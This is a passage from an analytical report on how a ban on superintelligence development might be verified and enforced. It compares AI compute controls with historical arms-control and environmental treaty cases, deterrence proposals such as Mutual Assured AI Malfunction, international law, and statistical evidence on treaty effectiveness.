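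The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected in October 1989, seventeen and a half years after the signing. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he described a program ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The two governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied the allegations. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to end. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected later that year and supplied more detail. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet government's records of the program are still classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who used to work in it.

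### Inspections of declared sites only

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to declare all its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects them for the treaty. For the treaty's first twenty years, the IAEA in practice checked only the material that states had declared, although its agreements let it demand a "special inspection" of other places. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who had gone into Iraq after the Gulf War, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the agency had never used this power, and that no member state was on record as having asked it to do so in Iraq. The IAEA also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

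Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's secret program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion from 1981 to 1991. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use a strong magnetic field to separate uranium-235, the lighter kind needed for a bomb, from uranium-238. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bombs and then given them up as slow and inefficient. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq would use them. Most of the parts were ordinary goods that no export rule covered. Iraq ordered the large iron cores from Europe as rough castings, to specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home.

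Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors were checking two declared reactors. It also secretly made a few grams of plutonium there, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs, in a reactor that was under inspection. Some of the plutonium came from a fuel bundle that was supposed to be for display.

The main production plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and had its own 175-megawatt substation. During the war, American planners thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They realised its importance only after a plane diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to carry equipment out. When the war, rather than the inspections, stopped the program, 8 of the planned 70 separators were running. The finished plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, and Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq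 was 18 to 30 months away from having enough for its first.

After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspections at any place and time. In April 1991 it declared that it had nothing to report, and later that month it listed some nuclear material and facilities. The first inspectors arrived in May. While they were there, an engineer from the calutron program fled the country, and his testimony helped them work out what Tarmiya was for. On 28 June a team arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah and was refused entry. Some of the inspectors climbed a water tower, saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back, and chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq admitted to a large enrichment program on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began.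 With unlimited inspection rights, intelligence and a defector's testimony, inspectors had exposed a program that routine inspections had missed for a decade.

The earlier failure was partly due to information not being shared. Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the United States knew before the war that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also producing refined uranium ore, but that the IAEA did not know.

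### The Additional Protocol

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA's members to agree that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that the protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and access to settle questions about undeclared material. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for samples, and Kelley notes that a few microscopic particles can be evidence of undeclared nuclear work.

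Under these rules, Iraq would have broken the agreement by keeping inspectors out of the calutron buildings at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to uncover because it was not a declared nuclear site, so someone would first have had to direct the inspectors to it.

Many states have not accepted the stricter rules. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements in 2024 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same figure for a year later, with 63 other states still under evaluation. Most of these states are probably not hiding anything, but establishing that takes a long time, even with the wider powers. It took the IAEA almost two decades in South Africa, which cooperated fully.

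A right to inspect undeclared sites can also go unused. Kelley counts only two attempts at a special inspection, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993, and thinks the IAEA has in practice forfeited the power. Demanding a special inspection amounts to publicly accusing a government, which can start a crisis, so the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can describe as voluntary. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

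### A banned gas in the open air

CFC-11 is an ozone-damaging gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. Governments report their own figures, and no international inspectors visit factories. But the gas leaks out, spreads through the atmosphere and stays there for decades, so scientists can check the reports without anyone's permission.

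Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that CFC-11 emissions had risen when they should have been falling. A second team then looked for the source, as its members explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and computer models that simulate how pollution travels based on weather data. Their results, published in 2019, pointed mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Between 2014 and 2017, emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before the rise.

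The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. It also says that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found that the region's emissions had returned to their earlier level of about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

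This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because outsiders found the violation without a defector or a war, and it largely stopped. But emissions began to rise in 2013, and it took five years to report the rise and six to trace it. Much of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out later. Estimates of this extra stock run from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, so the measurements showed only part of what the factories had produced. The politics were also unusually easy, because the violators were apparently companies trying to save money, and Beijing had little reason to protect them.

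### Chips compared with uranium

Aaron Scher of MIRI compares AI with these earlier bans in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). He supports a treaty, but uses the precedents only to argue that such controls are not unheard of, not that they would be easy.

Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison, and there is a good case for it. Both technologies need a scarce physical input (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large AI model) made in expensive plants that few countries can build. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make all the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. On this point AI may be easier to control than Iraq's program was, because Iraq could finish rough iron castings in its own workshops but could not have made an advanced chip such as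 the H100.

AI data centers also need a lot of electricity, but Iraq's experience suggests that power use alone may not identify a forbidden project. According to Scher, an H100 uses about as much power as an average home. That is a little over a kilowatt, so the substation at Tarmiya could have run more than 100,000 of them. The MIRI drafters think a site of that size would be easy to find. American planners found Tarmiya but misunderstood its purpose. Satellites have improved since 1991, but from the outside a data center training a forbidden model may still look much like one serving customers.

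This ambiguity is the best argument against the nuclear analogy. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it and come back a year later to see if any is missing. A calculation on a chip leaves nothing to weigh afterward, so inspectors would need trustworthy records or constant monitoring. Without them, forbidden work could go on at a declared data center that inspectors already visit, as it did at Tuwaitha.

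A trained model is also easier to keep than a bomb, because anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, while each new bomb needs more uranium. AI is closer to biology in this respect, since a laboratory can regrow a whole stock of bacteria from a single vial. Work in both fields can also be done at small sites. To find small data centers, Scher relies partly on the hope that companies will obey the law or that their employees will report them. The closest match may therefore be nuclear controls for the hardware needed to train a large model and biological controls for everything that comes afterwards.

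The nuclear comparison also has a political weakness. The IAEA's comprehensive inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while an AI ban would have to cover the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors in under their missile treaties, but those inspectors were mostly counting large objects. Letting inspectors examine secret material proved harder. Kelley describes the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to verify material from nuclear weapons without exposing the weapons' design. They tested devices that would measure the material but hide the classified details from inspectors, which is close to the "filterability" that Daley wants for AI. The three parties declared the project a success in 2002 but never put it into practice.

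Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons but private companies build AI, that AI gets more useful as it gets more dangerous, and that most people do not yet fear it as they fear nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He counts the danger of superintelligence to its own builder as a point in favour of a ban, since bombs and CFC-11 pose no closely comparable danger to their makers.

### Insiders and substitutes

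Defectors did a lot to expose both the Soviet and the Iraqi programs, but they came late. One senior defector in seventeen and a half years is very roughly a 6% chance in any given year. That estimate deserves little weight because it comes from a single case, but the case suggests that a program can employ thousands of people for many years without anybody exposing it, especially if few of them know its purpose.

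AI companies leak more than Soviet institutes did. Their researchers change employers, talk to journalists and can usually leave the country. But a government that had decided to cheat would choose its staff more carefully, and the technicians who kept the chips running would not need to know what the chips were computing. A treaty could make detection more likely by offering rewards and asylum to people who report violations. Soviet and Iraqi insiders had to risk reporting without any such offer.

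Substitutes for a banned technology reduce the temptation to cheat but do not remove it. Industry had alternatives to CFC-11, but some foam makers still preferred the banned gas. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable deterrent. The AI systems that the MIRI draft still allows could earn companies some of the money they hope to make from more advanced ones, but they would not satisfy a government seeking dominance.

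Much more money is also at stake in AI than in CFCs. Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of about $4 trillion in August 2025. Annual sales are a fairer comparison. Nvidia's were about $130 billion in its 2025 financial year, still about 13 times the CFC market.

### Whether discovery came in time

In Gan's model, a secret AI project needs at most a year to catch up. None of these violations came to light that quickly. Discovery took about nine years in Iraq and seventeen and a half in the Soviet Union. Even the rise in CFC-11 went unreported for five years.

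But inspectors only have to detect a violation before the project succeeds. Iraq's nuclear program was found after nine years, which was just soon enough, since Iraq still did not have a bomb. Detection came too late in the Soviet case, because the Soviet Union had stockpiled biological weapons long before Pasechnik defected. An AI training run may last only a few months, but inspectors may have a year or two longer if they can notice a secret project when it begins to collect chips or put up a building.

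Three cases are too few to yield a value for p, and they are not a random sample. They are well documented because somebody found them, and violations that nobody found are missing from the record. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than in these cases. South Africa shows how much a government can hide. According to Kelley, it built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993. It broke no agreement, because it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991. But IAEA inspectors had visited three of its other nuclear facilities for years and never found weapons work there. Outside observers guessed what had happened once South Africa declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, so the secret might have come out anyway.

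The record also leaves out violations that governments decided against because they were afraid of getting caught. Soviet documents described in the CISSM slides offer a rare view of something similar. In November 1986 the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership group, discussed the biological program because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a deadline of 18 months for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment that filled the weapons. The military and Biopreparat had the deadline extended into 1990. The prospect of inspections had persuaded the leadership to give up the weapons that inspectors might find, but it never stopped the advanced research that would let the Soviet Union make better ones.

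## Case studies: what happened after a violation was found

Detecting a violation deters cheating only if the other parties respond to it. In the cheating inequality, S is the loss they are actually willing to impose, and a government considering cheating can judge this by what happened to earlier violators. Past responses include sanctions, negotiations, withdrawal from the agreement, sabotage and bombing. They differed greatly in how much time they gained and in their downsides.

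### Sanctions and negotiation: North Korea

The IAEA caught North Korea early. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but its military planners expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

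The two governments made a deal instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors watch the freeze. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and organised a group of countries to build two power reactors. In October 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving the treaty. The UN Security Council imposed no penalty, largely because China opposed sanctions. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

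The deal with North Korea prevented new plutonium production for eight years. It cost well over a billion dollars, much of it South Korean money for reactors that nobody finished, which was a good price for the delay. But fourteen years passed between the first suspicious samples and the first nuclear test, and the heavy penalties came only after the weapons project had succeeded. They did not reverse it, and North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017.

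### Leaving the agreement: the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each had inspected the other's compliance. The right to inspect ended in 2001, about ten years after the last of these missiles were destroyed.

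Russia began testing a new cruise missile in the late 2000s. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Russia denied while making accusations of its own. In 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the missile. It left the treaty in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

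The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty did not delay Russia's missile, which Russia had already deployed and kept. It also ended the limits on both sides, although some American officials welcomed this because China had never been bound by them. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the leader likewise responds to cheating by restarting its own program. The INF case suggests that governments would be slow to do even that, since the United States left five years after accusing Russia of a violation. A return to competition was tolerable with missiles, but it would not be for governments that think superintelligence could kill everyone.

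### Bombing a reactor: Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha in Iraq. The IAEA had not reported a violation. Israel attacked because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and it wanted to strike before the reactor started up.

People still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq never got plutonium from Osirak and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard to divert material from the reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's effort had lacked direction and firm political support, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a serious secret program. The secret program that Davis and Kay described dates from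 1981, which fits her account.

Both sides may be partly right. The attack blocked one route to a bomb but helped push Iraq toward another, and ten years later Iraq still did not have enough uranium for one. The immediate consequences for Israel were small, because the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. The greater harm came later, when Iraq replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a program that they missed for a decade. A government whose large data center had been bombed would have the same reason to switch to smaller, hidden ones.

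### Sabotage, a deal and two wars: Iran

Other states have tried many ways to stop Iran's nuclear program. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions from 2006. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Natanz by altering their speed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Iran replaced the affected machines within about a year. The attack killed nobody and delayed the program by months at most.

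Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and accepted much closer inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. By American estimates, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer.

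On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the bombing later that month, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

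Estimates of the time gained by the strikes varied widely. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "maybe a few months", while the Director of National Intelligence said that rebuilding the three sites would take years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years", according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

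A later American assessment, reported by Middle East Eye, falls nearer the low end. Before the strikes, Iran could probably have built a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards it would have needed nine months to a year, a delay of three to nine months. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and after two months of fighting the estimate had not changed. The new attacks had mainly hit conventional military targets, and The Express Tribune (2026) concludes that a large further delay may require destroying or removing Iran's remaining enriched uranium.

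Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where that uranium is. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* puts the missing stock at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, and that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

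The strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by some months, but inspectors lost most of what they knew about it. People also died, and the war had not been settled by December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* warned in July 2025 that force could push Iran towards a weapon in the long run. Almost a year and a half later, Iran still had no known bomb. One estimate is that Iran would need "nine months to a year" to build one once it decided to go ahead, and fear of further attacks may be one reason it has not.

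Bombs wrecked Iran's buildings but left the uranium and the knowledge. An attack on a data center could fall short in a similar way. It would destroy very expensive chips that are hard to replace, but the people who know how to train a model could survive elsewhere, and so could copies of any model that had finished training.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Proposals for enforcing AI limits include similar responses. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that states in a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. The MIRI draft agreement also permits force as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating responses, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. It suggests that states may end up holding each other back with such threats by default.

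The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and might also lose control of it, so its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. A state that expected this would have less reason to start.

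Despite its name, MAIM works differently from the nuclear deterrence of mutual assured destruction, because states threaten to make the project fail rather than to retaliate after an attack. In the cheating inequality, MAIM mainly removes B, while nuclear deterrence relies on a huge S. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities and give each other some view of what happens inside them.

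### Where to draw the line

MAIM's critics ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real rush, since better algorithms leave few visible traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American rivals.

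Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own would be a usable red line. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving time to act. They add that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold.

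This is true of cyberattacks on a power grid, where the victim knows afterwards that something has happened and can recover. It is less reassuring when a state might not recover from missing a signal. MIRI objects that waiting for fully automated research means reacting at the last possible moment. It also says the argument is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

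MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A treaty would help most here, because "no training run above this size" is a far clearer rule than "no bid for dominance", and a state could less easily claim to have misunderstood a rule it had agreed to. But an early line also forbids a lot of harmless and profitable work, so it may be harder to get anyone to accept it.

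### Whether sabotage would work

Force might not stop a rival that has crossed a clear line. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers watch training runs closely and would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the two countries sabotaged each other constantly, but both kept advancing at a slower pace.

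Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would take time and money away from research.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for progress beyond today's level. If so, sabotaging data centers would be most effective now, while few leaders think it is justified, and less effective by the time more of them might. A ban that also limited research into more efficient training could keep sabotage effective for longer by prolonging AI developers' dependence on big data centers.

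In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step by which China might deter the United States, assuming the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The combined probability is about 25%. These numbers are personal guesses, but they show where an agreement might help. If both governments already accepted that superintelligence was a mortal danger, the first figure would be close to 100% and the combined probability would rise to about 36%. Raising it much further would require a threat that both sides believed.

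### Escalation

An attack on a rival's data center could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China would be risking nuclear retaliation even if it never fired a missile. Better defenses could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left.

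*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that fear can also encourage escalation, because a government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking. Threats would then be most believable when they were most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation and better information reduce it. Their argument is persuasive when MAIM is compared with an uncontrolled race, but less so when it is compared with a world where states simply promised to leave each other's projects alone.

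Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that no single moment gives one country the power to dominate. This would let the United States and China follow the approach he prefers, which is to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's projects closely and make their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience over threats in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

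Their advice may well lower the risk of war, but it conflicts with containment. Mazarr's measures include hiding, scattering and hardening AI infrastructure, each of which would make a ban harder to verify and harder to enforce by force.

A multi-sovereign variant of MAIM, published in 2026, would gather most of the leading computing power at a few sites run by an international body. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch the machines off remotely. The sites would be far from cities, and states capable of bombing them would keep that option. Switching the machines off is much less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But the great powers would first have to hand over the machines, and a state willing to do that probably doesn't need deterring.

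### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a binding measure. The sanctions on North Korea passed because no permanent member vetoed them, but the United States or China could veto similar sanctions against itself for breaking an AI ban.

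Self-defence is a weak legal basis for preventive attacks. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an attack that is about to happen, but the classic test, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, requires the need to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in six months does not meet that test. If a state waited until the danger was immediate, its legal case would be stronger, but it would be less likely to stop the project.

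Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, that disabling it is self-defence, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. Norms may change in this way. Members of an AI treaty could also agree in advance to forcible measures on their own territory, as they do in the MIRI draft. But it is doubtful how far a state can sign away the UN Charter's protection against the use of force, because the Charter takes priority over other treaties. A treaty also cannot bind a state that never joined it.

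International law permits milder responses more readily than military force. If one party seriously breaks a treaty, the others can suspend it, and they can usually restrict trade in sensitive technology without asking the Security Council. Weak legal grounds did not stop Israel from bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, or Israel and the United States from bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Legal grounds matter more for whether allies help and whether the target feels entitled to retaliate.

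### Violators with nuclear weapons

The cases so far seem to support a blunt version of the enforcement objection, that nobody can punish a nuclear power. Israel and the United States bombed Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. North Korea has been sanctioned but not attacked since its first nuclear test, and Russia's penalty for the banned missile was slight. An AI ban would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, which are both nuclear powers.

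One reply is that each country can still hurt the other's AI projects without threatening its survival. States already break into each other's computers, and nobody has responded with nuclear weapons, so threats of the mildest sabotage are credible even against a nuclear power. This sabotage may gain only months, but even that is useful. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, delaying a secret project by six months would give the other side 50% more time to respond.

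Another reply is that neither the United States nor China makes its best chips alone, and American industry needs rare-earth metals that are mostly refined in China. Either country could suffer badly if the other cut off supplies. That threat is good leverage against a slow build-up but works poorly against a sudden dash, because a state that already has enough chips for one large training run doesn't need more to finish it.

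A nuclear power has also given way to pressure. In 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The United States complained for years and made further arms agreements harder to get while the radar stood. Moscow halted construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and then tore the radar down. A secret AI project would be a harder case, since the Soviet leadership wanted those agreements and the radar would not have won it a war. Still, the pressure worked without force, and it had time to work because the radar was an enormous building, years from being finished.

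## Statistical studies: whether treaties change what states do

Social scientists have compared many treaties, or many countries, at once to find out how well treaties usually work, which a handful of famous violations cannot show. Their main difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways the treaty did not cause.

### A review of 224 evaluations

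Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in the journal PNAS in 2022. They looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among three or more countries. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies, but only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

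The studies measured very different outcomes, from child labour to trade flows. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty seems to have cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, Z is 2, which is about the level at which researchers stop attributing a result to chance. The team then averaged the results for each policy area and checked which treaty features were associated with better results.

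Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, add that some treaties may have done harm. For instance, child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments wanted the diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences for ignoring the treaty.

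Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help treaties was a formal enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the cheating inequality, because a better chance of catching violators (p) deters little if the loss they suffer (S) is close to zero. But states choose which enforcement clauses to accept. If they agree to penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, the clauses will correlate with success without causing it.

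Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds of signatories, possibly because small groups are more like-minded or hold each other to account. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that starts with the United States and China.

The timing of the effects is harder to interpret. Hoffman reports on the website Democracy Without Borders that studies measuring from a treaty's ratification found much smaller effects, and those measuring from its entry into force found none. He and Poirier think that negotiating and signing a treaty changes behaviour by changing what governments regard as normal. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change. The improvement would then also appear around the signing, but the treaty would have caused little of it.

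### How much the review says about arms and technology

Very little of this evidence concerns agreements like an AI ban. Only one of the six policy areas is security, and none is technology. The review began as a study of health, and its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of areas to compare, but not arms. The review also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the American-Soviet agreements, including the INF Treaty, which are among the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

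The lack of a measurable effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) examined over 16,000 statistical tests from about 2,000 articles and found that the median analysis had about 10% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the expected size only about one time in ten. Combining studies helps, but less when there are few to combine. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may not have had enough rigorous study.

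Z-statistics may make the contrast with trade look sharper than it is, because they rise with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With four times as many independent observations, the standard error in the child labour example would halve, and the same 4-point fall would have a Z of 4. Governments publish a lot of data about trade and very little about secret weapons programs, so part of the gap between trade and security treaties could come from the difference in the amount of data.

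### The selection problem

Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in a certain weapon and the other 20 want it. A treaty bans the weapon, the 80 join, and the 20 stay out and build it. Comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look effective, even though it changed no state's behavior.

Now suppose that pressure from allies persuades 10 of the 20 to join and give up their plans. Compliance among members is still 100%, and every outsider still has the weapon, but this time the treaty has prevented 10 weapons programs. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from compliance figures. They would have to know what each member would have done without the treaty, and governments have good reason to hide this.

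### Whether good compliance is good news

In the 1990s, political scientists and lawyers argued about whether treaties change what states do. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) start from the assumption that states tend to keep their agreements. They say that nobody can prove this statistically. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not clear how to combine those cases into a measure of compliance. But they find the assumption plausible because states help write the treaties they sign, so the terms suit them at least partly. They add that it takes effort to keep recalculating whether a treaty is worthwhile, that officials follow rules by habit, and that anyone in a government who proposes an outright violation has to do a lot of persuading.

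In their view, states usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or administrative capacity to comply, or because circumstances have changed. Sanctions are then a poor remedy. They are costly and hard to organise, and they may not work. It makes more sense to clarify the rules, help struggling states and make every state's conduct more visible. People call this the managerial approach.

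Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties and seldom punish violations. They think this is because most treaties require little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The need for enforcement depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating.

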